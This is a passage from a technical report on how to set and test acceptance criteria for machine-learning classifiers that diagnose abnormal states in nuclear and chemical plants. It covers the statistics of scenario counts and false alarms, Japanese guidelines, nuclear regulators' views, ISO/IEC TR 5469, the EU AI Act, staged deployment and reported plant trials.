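Each event also needs enough scenarios of its own. If 299 scenarios cover ten events equally, each event has about 30, and even a perfect result supports only the 9.5% limit for each event. Supporting a 1% limit for each of the ten events takes 2,990 scenarios. At half an hour per scenario, running them takes 62 days on one simulator in real time. Covering all 82 abnormal operating procedures of the APR1400 in the same way takes about 17 months.

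Those counts give 95% confidence in each claim separately. A simple and slightly cautious way to get 95% confidence that all ten claims are true is to divide the 5% equally among them. Replacing 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula raises the number of scenarios per event from 299 to 528.

### Matching the scenarios to service

A miss rate depends on the mix of scenarios. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells and define the overall probability of misclassification as

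$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\text{Op}_i$ is the chance that an input in service falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate in that cell. The set of chances is called the operational profile.

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of mild leaks and no severe ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 2.5%, but if 80% of leaks in service are mild, the miss rate in service is 4%. Dong and colleagues warn that developers usually collect balanced training data, which does not represent the operational profile. Test scenarios spread evenly over a simulator's severity range have the same problem.

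Maintenance records and reports from similar plants can give a rough profile of how common each condition is, but much of it will depend on judgement because some faults are rare. Where the profile is uncertain, the owner can set a separate limit for the hardest group, such as mild leaks. If the classifier meets that limit, misjudging how common mild leaks are matters much less.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

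Some safety requirements are far stricter than one failure in 100 or 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil aircraft. They consider software that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing and an assessor with no other evidence. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After running for some time without failure, the software has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. An assessor would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before the software had a 50% chance of completing another billion.

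Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. That time is over a million years if one copy is tested and 114 years if 10,000 copies are tested at once.

Repairing the software after each failure does not solve this. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times as long as that average, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times as long. Testing found the frequent faults first, and the remaining rare ones took much longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because it can change answers that were right.

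The argument does not rule out useful claims about an advisory classifier. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that science can support claims of relatively modest reliability, and a 1% miss rate is modest. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Abnormal events partly fit this exception. At 12 events a year, 299 events would take 25 years of operation, but a simulator can produce them in 150 hours.

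A classifier that starts a response automatically might need a much lower failure rate. Testing against a limit of one in a million would take about three million half-hour scenarios, or 171 years on one simulator. Such a function needs other protection, such as a conventional interlock that blocks dangerous actions.

The more immediate problem is the difference between the simulator and the plant, which no number of simulator scenarios can measure. If a plant has recordings of five real faults and the classifier identifies all five correctly, the same formula still gives an upper bound of 45% on the miss rate.

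Engineers also disagree about how far to go in quantifying software reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantification helps show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and that it can be done in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in every case. It is practical for an advisory classifier with a good simulator.

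### What Bayesian assessment adds

Bayesian methods combine test results with what the assessor believed beforehand, so strong earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini use these methods but do not think they are enough to justify very strict reliability claims. In one of their examples, an assessor wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand hours, so the assessor must believe the claim almost fully before the test begins.

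It is hard to justify prior beliefs about every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to develop an approach in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them.

Salako and Muhammad extend it to classifiers with two kinds of error. Suppose the assessor starts with confidence $a$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value $b$. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, their result reduces to

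$$\text{confidence} \ge \frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

The table applies this to the misses for one plant event, with $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $b = 1\%$.

| Prior confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.1% | Scenarios without a miss for 95% confidence in at most 1% |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Prior confidence of 90% saves more than 200 scenarios per event, but the assessor has to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all $s$ of its earlier projects. If the assessor starts with no knowledge of the method's success rate, the expected chance that it succeeds again is $(s+1)/(s+2)$. Eight successes in eight projects would justify 90% confidence, and three in three would justify 80%. A developer with no earlier projects gets 50%, which saves no scenarios compared with the ordinary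 rule. An earlier project counts as a success only if its classifier really had a miss rate of at most 0.1%, which would have taken a lot of testing to establish.

The method is more useful for interpreting a failure. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who records only "one error", without noting whether it was a false alarm or a miss, can be far too optimistic. In one of their examples, an assessor who separates the two kinds of error needs about a thousand times as many further successes to regain the lost confidence. If the assessor cannot rule out that one kind almost never happens, no number of successes is enough. A plant should therefore record misses, false alarms and wrong diagnoses separately, and note which conditions were confused in each wrong diagnosis.

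Dong and colleagues estimate the error rate in each cell by testing many small variations of an input, then weight the results by the operational profile. This uses more information than a count of right and wrong answers. But most cells contain no labelled data, and for those cells they treat the network's most frequent output as correct. If the network is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method therefore counts its errors as correct answers.

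This may explain a worrying result on their simplest example, which has only two inputs. They estimated with 97.5% confidence that the error rate was below 0.49%, although the network had misclassified 1.8% of its test data. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so for images they had to compress the data and sample a limited number of cells. A plant classifier with a thousand inputs would have the same difficulty. For now, a plain count of independent scenarios is easier to defend.

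### An example acceptance table

The hypothetical classifier below advises operators and classifies the plant's condition every 30 seconds. It announces a pump trip after two matching reports in a row and a leak after three. The table covers the two cooling water faults, and every other fault on the list would need similar rows. The limits and results are illustrative. Reaching a pass mark gives 95% confidence that the classifier meets the corresponding limit, assuming independent trials.

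| Criterion | Limit | Pass mark | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Pump trip: no name within 3 minutes, or "don't know" | Below 2.5% | At most 2 of 299 scenarios | 0 | Yes |
| Leak: no name within 15 minutes, or "don't know" | Below 2.5% | At most 2 of 299 scenarios | 2 | Yes |
| The same, for mild leaks only | Below 10% | At most 1 of 60 scenarios | 1 | Yes |
| Pump trip reported as a leak | Below 1% | 0 of 299 scenarios | 0 | Yes |
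| Leak reported as a pump trip | Below 1% | 0 of 299 scenarios | 1 | **No** |
| Water entering the loop (not on the list) reported as a listed fault | Below 10% | 0 of 29 scenarios | 0 | Yes |
| Failed level sensor in normal operation reported as a plant fault | Below 10% | 0 of 29 scenarios | 0 | Yes |
| False alarms | Below 1 a month | At most 6 in 12 months of plant records | 4 | Yes |
| "Don't know" messages in normal operation | Below 2 a month | At most 15 in 12 months of plant records | 9 | Yes |
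| Leak named at least 3 minutes before the level alarm | More than half of leaks | At least 165 of 299 scenarios | 231 | Yes |
| Leak detected earlier than by PCA with as many false alarms | More than half of leaks | At least 165 of 299 scenarios | 171 | Yes |

The limits on missed and misidentified leaks come from the fault-tree calculation, and the time limits come from the hazard table. With 12 real events a year across the plant, the limit of one false alarm a month means that about half of all alarms would be true.

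The classifier fails because it classified one leak as a pump trip. Its 99.7% success rate on that row may well be good enough, but one error in 299 scenarios does not support the claim at the agreed confidence. The developer could retrain the network, or change the software to report "pump trip or leak" when the two scores are close and let operators check the motor current. After either change, the classifier has to pass every row again on new scenarios.

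## What regulators and standards ask for

Japan's guidelines for petroleum and chemical plants do not prescribe the numbers for an owner's acceptance table. Neither do the joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, the ISO/IEC report on functional safety or the EU AI Act. These documents are more useful for deciding how strict the evidence has to be, and the EU Act legally requires some of that evidence.

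### Japan's three kinds of quality

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) come closest to a working procedure. They cover refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. The ministries adapted them from a general machine-learning guideline by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, because plant owners were reluctant to trust AI with anything important. One owner told the ministries that it would leave only non-critical equipment to AI, and that such equipment might not need maintenance anyway.

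The procedure starts with "quality in use", which is what the whole system must achieve for its users. In the cooling water example, operators must learn of a leak early enough to stop it. "External quality" is what the machine-learning component must deliver to meet that goal, such as identifying at least 97.5% of leaks within 15 minutes. "Internal quality" concerns how developers build and maintain the component. It has eight parts, including the stability of the trained model, its upkeep in service and the coverage of the data. For adequate coverage, the training runs should include slow and mild leaks, for example.

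The ministries divide the first two qualities into risk avoidance and performance. Risk avoidance covers errors that could hurt people or damage the plant, such as a missed leak. Performance covers errors that are tolerable individually but become a problem when there are many of them, such as false alarms.

The guidelines apply only to the machine-learning component. Hardware, other software, operating procedures and cyber security need separate checks. Each plant also needs its own assessment, even if it uses the same trained model as another plant. This is sensible because Cho and Lee found differences between the simulators of two very similar reactors.

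### Setting the required level

The four levels of risk avoidance are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. In the simplest case, the owner looks up the level in a table, based on the worst effect of a wrong output and the part people play in the decision. The version below leaves out the row for very minor injuries that people can easily avoid.

| Effect of a wrong output | Output acts directly on the plant | A person checks it and decides | Output is only supplementary information |
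|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury needing treatment, or damage of at least 10 million yen | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below 10 million yen | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependably a safety function must work. The term comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with electronic and programmable protection systems. The ministries do not allow a machine-learning component to be rated SIL 2 or higher. If the assessment puts a component at that level, the owner has to redesign the system so that something else provides the protection. A component with SIL 1 gets risk-avoidance level 1.

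The table is deliberately cautious because it assumes that the dangerous situation is common. A leak that occurs once in 50 years gets the same level as one that occurs every month, whereas the fault-tree calculation in the previous section accounted for frequency.

If the level is 0.2 or 0.1, an owner can lower it by one step by adding an "external safety mechanism", conventional software or hardware that constantly monitors the model's output and corrects or blocks it. For a cooling water classifier, a simple rule could block the message "pump trip" while the pump's motor is still drawing current. The engineers must base the mechanism's design on a SIL assessment. An interlock, which protects the plant whatever the classifier reports, can instead reduce the severity and so move the classifier to a lower row of the table.

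Performance has three levels. Level 0 is for projects that are still finding out what to measure, and level 1 is for best-effort targets. Level 2 is for systems that must reach a given performance, for example under a contract, or whose required performance is very high.

The stricter of the two results determines how thorough the development has to be:

| Risk avoidance | Performance | Internal quality required |
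|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1 | Level 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | Level 2 |
| 1 | – | Level 3 |

Developers meet a level by fulfilling every requirement on its checklist or explaining why one does not apply.

### The link to HAZOP and FMEA

Chemical plants already have methods for finding hazards, including the HAZOP described in the previous section. In another, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component could fail and trace the consequences.

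Under the Japanese procedure, the owner can use the simple table without a new SIL assessment if a study has confirmed that the plant is safe. For example, a HAZOP may have found no dangerous scenarios, or found that the machine-learning system neither starts one nor helps it spread. The owner can also use the results to choose the severity row if good evidence supports them.

A HAZOP that predates the classifier can't show that the classifier's messages are harmless. Specialists would have to extend it to cover the classifier's errors.

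The first edition of the guidelines appeared in November 2020 and the second in March 2021. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the main changes, including a clearer explanation of the link to HAZOP and FMEA, answers to common questions, and seven worked examples.

The guidelines are not binding. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent the second edition to local authorities with a notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), which it described as advice under the Fire Organization Act. The ministries intended to keep reviewing the guidelines, so a plant should check their shared website for a newer edition before citing this one. Japan also has general AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドライン*, these offer guiding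 principles and encourage voluntary measures.

### Who chooses the numbers

The ministries leave accuracy targets to the plant owner and the vendor. The closest thing to a numeric target is a reference range for SIL 1. A safety function at this level that acts only rarely may fail, on average, in 1% to 10% of the cases where the plant needs it. The invented limits for leaks in the previous section, 2.5% for missed events and 1% for wrong names, add up to 3.5%, which is within this range.

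That comparison is only a rough guide. The functional safety standard for software prescribes development techniques for each SIL instead of a failure probability, because such a probability is hard to demonstrate. The ministries also warn that a component with risk-avoidance level 1 does not automatically qualify for use at SIL 1.

The owner and vendor may agree on the targets after a proof of concept, a trial project that shows whether the idea works. This timing is a weakness because the vendor could propose whatever score the trial reached. One of the level 1 requirements limits this risk. If the test allows some errors, the developers must set and record the criteria in advance. An owner can use the proof of concept to learn what is achievable, derive the limits from the hazard, and then run the final test on new scenarios.

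### Detecting early signs of abnormality

The guidelines include five use cases:

- predicting the thickness of pipe walls
- deciding from photographs which pipes need a visual inspection
- diagnosing the deterioration of equipment
- detecting early signs of abnormality in the plant
- optimising its operation

The second and third use classifiers to assess the condition of pipes and equipment. None of the five classifies plant data into named process faults.

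The fourth, an anomaly detector, is the closest. It should warn operators of trouble from 20–30 minutes to a few days ahead. It also indicates the problem's location, severity and related readings, which helps operators diagnose the fault.

The ministries set four requirements for the detector:

| What operators need | What the detector must do | Type of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings under varied plant conditions | Miss as few signs of abnormality as possible | Risk avoidance |
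| Correct location, severity and related readings | Get these wrong as rarely as possible | Risk avoidance |
| Time to prevent an accident | Detect the problem by a set time | Risk avoidance |
| Few enough alerts to check | Keep false alarms below a set level | Performance |

They explain why the first row has no maximum error rate. A plant has few records of real abnormalities, so the detector should at least recognise all of those, as well as simulated cases that are clearly abnormal. This is a reasonable minimum but a weak test, because a few recorded faults are not enough to estimate the miss rate well, and clearly abnormal cases are the easiest to detect. The mild faults that Hartung and colleagues' detectors handled poorly would need separate tests.

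In their executive summary, the ministries tentatively give this example a risk-avoidance level of 0.1, but their table doesn't produce that result. Operators check each alert before acting, which puts the detector in the middle column, and the example has no external safety mechanism to lower the level. The only possible results are therefore 0, 0.2 or a SIL assessment. A result of 0.2 would require the second level of internal quality instead of the first. An owner should work through the table rather than copy the level from the example.

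The advice on data is more specific. Developers train the detector on real records of normal operation, which should cover day and night, different seasons, and both steady and changing operation. An expert has to confirm that the records are normal. This check could have caught the suspected anomalies in the training data of Hartung and colleagues' distillation study.

Developers may add simulated data to the test set's few real records of abnormal operation, but they should first fully verify that the simulator is valid. The ministries do not explain how, but the signal-by-signal comparison of simulator and plant described earlier would be one way.

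The ministries do not require the detector's training data to cover every abnormality, but a classifier cannot be exempt in this way because it needs examples of each fault on its list. If the classifier is trained on a simulator, the simulator's validity affects the training as well as the test.

### The worked examples

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes how companies applied the procedure to seven real projects. The project closest to abnormality detection is by the engineering company Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil. Their model predicts one sensor's value from other readings, such as pressures, temperatures, vibration and valve positions. A large difference between the predicted and measured values would presumably indicate a problem. The system estimates how abnormal the plant's state is and which area is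 affected.

The companies wanted to minimise missed abnormalities, keep false alarms below a threshold, give results by a set time and identify the cause correctly in more than a set share of cases. The summary gives no figure for any of these. In an example from JGC Japan, a model that predicts pipe corrosion must raise its alarm a certain number of hours in advance, but that number is also missing, with a blank circle in its place.

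Chiyoda and Seibu Oil also put the warning time and the cause under performance, whereas the ministries' use case puts the warning time and the location under risk avoidance. This choice can change the required level. The warning time belongs under risk avoidance if a late warning could lead to an injury.

Three of the other projects contain ideas that would suit a plant classifier:

- Yokogawa and JSR trained a model to recommend energy-saving settings for a distillation column. They trained it on a process simulator and planned the test on a year of data from the real equipment. A classifier developer could do the same, although a typical year would include few faults.
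- ENEOS and Preferred Networks required their operating model to report when the plant was outside the conditions it had learned. They set out to limit how often it treated unfamiliar conditions as familiar, which is the equivalent of a classifier's false acceptance rate.
- Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC built a classifier that sorts photographs of pipes into three grades of corrosion. They treated only one kind of confusion as a safety matter: reporting "no problem" for a pipe that needs repair or follow-up. Inspectors continued their usual patrols alongside it.

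These examples help an owner decide which errors to limit and how to record them, but not how many errors to accept.

### What the nuclear regulators say

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out the shared views of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US NRC. The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of them accepts an AI system, the other two may still decide differently.

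The regulators sort AI systems by the consequences of failure and by autonomy:

| | People can check the output before acting | Little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3 | Region 4 |

A classifier that advises operators belongs in region 1 or 3, and one that starts a response automatically could be in region 4. But the region depends on whether people can check the output in a reasonable time, so the same classifier can belong in different regions for different faults. Operators have time to compare the diagnosis of a slow leak with other readings, but if a fault leaves them only a minute, they may have to act on the diagnosis without checking it, even if the system is officially advisory.

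A judgment that an AI system's failure would have low consequences also needs careful checking. The regulators give the example of a system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and puts unnecessary demands on its protection systems. A classifier that sent operators to the wrong procedure could have a similar indirect effect.

One of their examples, an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions, is close to an abnormal-state classifier. No specific standard covers it. They would expect the plant to find the most suitable existing standards, such as those on control rooms and software safety, and identify where the AI system does not fit them. The plant would then have to manage the remaining risk, perhaps with conventional equipment. They also recommend the simplest technology that does the job, which is another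 reason to compare a neural network with a simple statistical method such as PCA.

The regulators want developers to test a system on data independent of its training data, and to check the data for gaps, bias and errors. They warn that performance can differ between a test environment and real use, but do not discuss plant simulators. They also recommend monitoring after installation, because plant conditions may drift away from those in the training data.

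They write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that for most AI systems, testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety. They are right about the safety of a system in a plant. The scenario counts in the previous section are consistent with this view, because they support only a limited claim about events like the simulated ones.

They rely on the rest of the system. If conventional equipment limits what the AI can do, or an independent system can handle its failures, the plant's safety case does not need an exact failure probability. Japan's external safety mechanisms and interlocks serve the same purpose.

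The paper refers to the NRC's 2023 strategic plan for its scale of autonomy. Neither document sets a specific test for classifiers. The regulators thought standards for nuclear AI were unlikely to be ready soon and recommended starting with existing nuclear standards. Any new rules or guidance would go through each regulator's usual process.

Other nuclear bodies also treat the subject as unfinished. IEC (2023), the international standards body for electrical equipment, puts accident and transient identification in an annex to its technical report TR 63468. The annex covers applications beyond the scope of the IEC committee for nuclear instrumentation. According to a research report on ONR's website, methods for validating machine-learning systems are still under development.

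The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, report NR-T-1.26, is in a series that presents good practices, advances in technology and practical examples. It is a technical report, not an IAEA safety standard, so a plant can draw on it for methods but cannot use it to show that the plant meets a licensing requirement.

### Machine learning and functional safety

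ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, *Functional safety and AI systems*, addresses a problem with existing functional safety standards, which assume that engineers can specify and review the software's logic. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.

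The report classifies each application in two ways, first by how the AI affects safety. A classifier that automatically started a protective action would be part of a safety function. An advisory classifier would normally be outside that function, but could still affect safety indirectly, for example by making the protection system act more often. A classifier isolated so well that it cannot affect safety goes into the least demanding category.

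The technology is also classed by how well engineers can justify it. In class I, they can apply existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but other methods can fill the gaps. In class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A large neural network with a thousand inputs would not fit class I. To place it in class II, its developers would need to show that tests on unseen scenarios, checks against plant data and conventional safeguards are enough to fill the gaps.

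ISO and IEC planned a successor to the technical report, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, a specification can contain requirements, but it becomes binding only through a law, a regulator or a contract. An owner who wants to include it in a contract should first check which parts are available, then name the edition in the contract.

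### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a plant classifier could become a high-risk system in two ways:

1. It is a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure that supplies water, gas, heating or electricity. This could include a classifier in a nuclear power station, but not one in a plant that makes solvents.
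2. It is a safety component of a product under certain EU product laws, such as those on pressure equipment, and the product needs an assessment by an independent body.

The owner's safety argument therefore depends heavily on the classifier's role. If the classifier only adds advice to a full set of alarms and procedures, the owner can argue that its failure does not endanger anyone. That argument is much weaker once operators rely on the classifier, and it fails if the classifier starts a protective action.

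The Act also exempts some systems in the first group that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare information for a human assessment. A classifier that tells operators which fault they have would be hard to fit into this exemption, because it is meant to influence their decision. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons.

For high-risk systems, the main duties that affect testing are:

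- **Test criteria (Article 9).** The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand.
- **Data (Article 10).** The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the setting in which people will use the system.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits and override it, and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much.
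- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout its life. The instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup arrangements.

The Act does not set a numerical threshold for "appropriate". An acceptance table with limits derived from the hazard would fit Article 9 well. A simulator that differs from the plant is a problem under Article 10, because its data may not represent the setting where the classifier will be used. Tests with failed sensors would support the claim of robustness. A plant operator that develops a classifier and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider, so these duties can fall on operators as well as outside vendors.

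Lawmakers postponed the duties in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure group and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

### The documents compared

| Document | Binding? | Evidence | Numerical pass mark? | Simulator data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison Council of Three Ministries, plant guidelines | No, official advice | Required levels, a completed checklist for data and development, and test results | No, only a reference range for SIL 1 | Allowed where real data are scarce, if developers verify the simulator |
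| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, joint paper | No, neither requirement nor guidance | Analysis of failures, suitable data, independent tests, safeguards and monitoring | No | No specific advice, but a warning that test and real conditions can differ |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | No, technical report | Role in safety, class of technology and methods to fill the gaps in existing standards | No | Simulation can be part of testing, alongside physical tests |
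| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from the dates above | Risk management, representative data, tests against thresholds set in advance, and stated accuracy | No, the provider sets the thresholds | No specific rule, but the data must suit the place of use |

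## Trial operation in the plant and monitoring afterwards

A classifier that has passed its acceptance tests still has to work on live plant data, and the owner can check this before giving it any influence. The IAEA report describes two ways to limit the risk. In parallel deployment, the new system runs beside the existing one, which remains the official source. In gradual deployment, the owner enables the new system's functions step by step. For an abnormal-state classifier, the two combine into four stages:

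| Stage | Who sees the output | What the owner can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded plant data | Developers | False alarms in past operation, answers on recorded faults | Effects of live delays and data gaps |
| Shadow operation | Engineers outside the control room | False alarms today, timing, agreement with operators' own diagnoses | Recall on rare events, effect on operators |
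| Advice beside existing alarms | Operators | Workload, how often operators accept or reject the advice | Recall on rare events, how operators would have done without advice |
| Wider reliance | Operators, with procedures or staffing that assume the tool works | Outcomes of real events | Recall on rare events |

Replay takes the least time of any stage because a computer can work through years of records in days. The records must be ones the developers did not use for training or adaptation. They must also be detailed enough for the classifier. Many plants archive only averages or large changes, and a classifier that needs a reading every second cannot run properly on those.

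The choice of operating periods also matters. In the 1990s, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency ran a benchmark for neural networks using measurements from an operating nuclear plant. Its report singles out stretch-out operation, when a reactor runs past its planned refuelling date at slowly falling power, as important for judging how well a network generalises.

According to the IAEA report, failures during parallel deployment have no consequences, and staff can use the period to get to know the tool. These two benefits conflict, because a wrong diagnosis can influence operators once they can see the output. During shadow operation the owner should therefore hide the output from the control room, which also keeps the operators' diagnoses independent enough to compare with the classifier's.

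The installed model must also be the one that passed the tests. *Extended Testing Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of an Intelligent Decision Support System* (Jang and Koo, 2026) proposes comparing a digital fingerprint of the model file before and after installation. It also proposes trying to install an unauthorised file, to confirm that the system rejects it, and checking that nothing can retrain or replace the model while it runs.

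### What eight weeks of normal running can show

If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the number in a period $T$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda T$. After $k$ false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the rate is the value $\lambda_U$ at which so low a count would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-\lambda_U T}\,\frac{(\lambda_U T)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

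Suppose a classifier raises two false alarms in eight weeks (1.84 months) of shadow operation. The best estimate of its false-alarm rate is 1.1 a month. For $k = 2$ the equation gives $\lambda_U T = 6.30$, so the true rate could be as high as 3.4 a month. The table gives the upper limit on the monthly rate for other results.

| False alarms observed | $\lambda_U T$ | After 8 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
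|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.4 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.88 |

Eight weeks therefore cannot support a limit of one false alarm a month, even if none occurs.

The formula also assumes that the trial resembles later operation. If every pump switch causes a false alarm, the future false-alarm rate depends on how often operators switch pumps, and a trial without any switches would not reveal the problem. The trial record should therefore list the power changes, switchovers and equipment tests that took place.

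Somebody also has to decide which alarms were false. An unexplained alarm may be the first sign of a real fault, so one workable rule is to count it as false only if maintenance staff have not found a cause within 60 days.

An eight-week trial is too short to estimate recall reliably. In a plant with 12 abnormal events a year, it would include about two. If the classifier named both correctly, its miss rate could still be as high as 78%, by the formula for independent trials in the section on acceptance criteria. A leak that occurs once every two years has a 7% chance of appearing during the trial. Collecting the 59 leaks needed to support a 5% miss rate would take 118 years.

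Even these few events are easy to miscount. If engineers investigate only the classifier's alarms, they will not learn of the faults it missed. They also have to search alarm logs, repair orders and operators' notes for real events during which the classifier reported "normal".

### Trials at real plants

Most of the trials below involve anomaly detectors. One of the better-known early efforts was at Borssele, a 480-megawatt pressurised water reactor in the Netherlands. *On-line neuro-expert monitoring system for Borssele Nuclear Power Plant* describes neural networks that model the plant and detect anomalies. An expert system, which is a program that applies written rules, diagnosed the plant's status from the networks' outputs and from knowledge obtained on a simulator. The developers tested the combined system off line, which corresponds to the replay stage. The abstract reports success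 but gives no duration, number of faults or error rates.

The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute's *Early Fault Detection with a Neural Network* (1996) reports that a similar detector gave early warning of various anomalies in "an actual plant", which it does not name. In its one detailed example, the detector flagged a leaking steam valve after three seconds, while the conventional alarm took 30. The institute does not state whether the leak was real or simulated.

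*Real-time Nuclear Power Plant Monitoring with Neural Network* (Nabeshima, Suzudo and colleagues, 1998) reports that a neural-network detector found small anomalies during start-up, shutdown and steady operation. A later version went on line at the HTTR, a 30-megawatt test reactor in Japan. *Integrated On-line Plant Monitoring System for HTTR with Neural Networks* (Nabeshima, Subekti and colleagues, 2008) describes its detection as reliable during safety demonstration tests. Such tests suit a trial because engineers disturb a real reactor on purpose and know exactly when they did so.

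The recent deployments are Korean, and the figures come from the operator, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP). Since August 2022, KHNP has used AI to monitor vibration in pumps, generators and turbines. The Korea Times (2024) reported that by May 2024 the system had issued 285 alarms, of which 58, about one in five, led to action. The others may have been false, or correct but too minor to act on. The report does not mention missed faults, and the system is for detecting damaged machines, not abnormal states of the whole plant.

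KHNP also has an early-warning system that monitors operating data from all its nuclear plants. According to a company profile, Dong-Ilbo's *원전 안전도 AI 시대… 세계 첫 생성형 AI 운영* (2026), the system caught 11 precursors of shutdowns and prevented losses of about 168 billion won. This figure, about 15 billion won per precursor, is presumably based on the assumption that each would have led to a shutdown without the system. The profile doesn't give the number of false alarms or missed precursors, or any way to check that assumption.

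The clearest example of a staged introduction is KHNP's TOSS, which uses decision logic rather than a neural network. It checks live signals and warns operators when the plant no longer meets one of the limiting conditions in its operating rules. ZDNet Korea's *한수원, 인적오류 ‘제로’ 도전…발전소 운전원지원시스템(TOSS) 본격 운영* reports that the company checked the version for the APR1400 on a simulator with experienced operators. A two-month pilot followed, and in March 2026 the company announced regular use at Saeul 1 and 2. The company says the pilot confirmed the system's reliability, but it published no count of false alarms. Two months without any would support an upper limit of 1.5 false alarms a month.

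*Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) describes a system closer to the classifiers discussed here, which the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has been developing since 2022. One module diagnoses abnormal situations, while others check the signals, predict the time left before a reactor trip and suggest actions. The institute plans to evaluate the finished system on KHNP's simulation testbed.

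Jang and Koo, from the same institute, explain that they have to validate their prototype with simulator data, streamed or replayed in real time, because plant data are restricted. Their 2026 paper sets out a test plan and reports no results. A testbed can show how the software and the operators perform together, but it cannot be used to measure the false-alarm rate in the field.

| System | Type | Setting | Reported result |
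|---|---|---|---|
| Borssele | Detector with rule-based diagnosis | Off-line test | Success, without error rates |
| HTTR | Detector | On line during demonstration tests | Reliable detection, without error rates |
| KHNP vibration monitoring | Detector for machine faults | In use since August 2022 | 285 alarms and 58 actions (company figures) |
| KHNP early warning | Detector | In use | 11 precursors caught (company figure) |
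| TOSS | Decision logic | Two-month pilot, then regular use | Reliability confirmed (company claim) |
| Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute | Classifier within an operator-support system | Planned simulator evaluation | None yet |

None of these trials provides both recall and a false-alarm rate for a neural classifier that names process faults in a working plant.

### How operators change the outcome

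Advice helps only if operators gain more from correct messages than they lose from wrong ones. Let $u$ be their success rate without advice, $c$ their rate with a correct diagnosis on the screen and $w$ their rate with a wrong one. If a share $A$ of the diagnoses is correct, operators succeed in $Ac + (1-A)w$ of events. The advice is an improvement if

$$A > \frac{u-w}{c-w}$$

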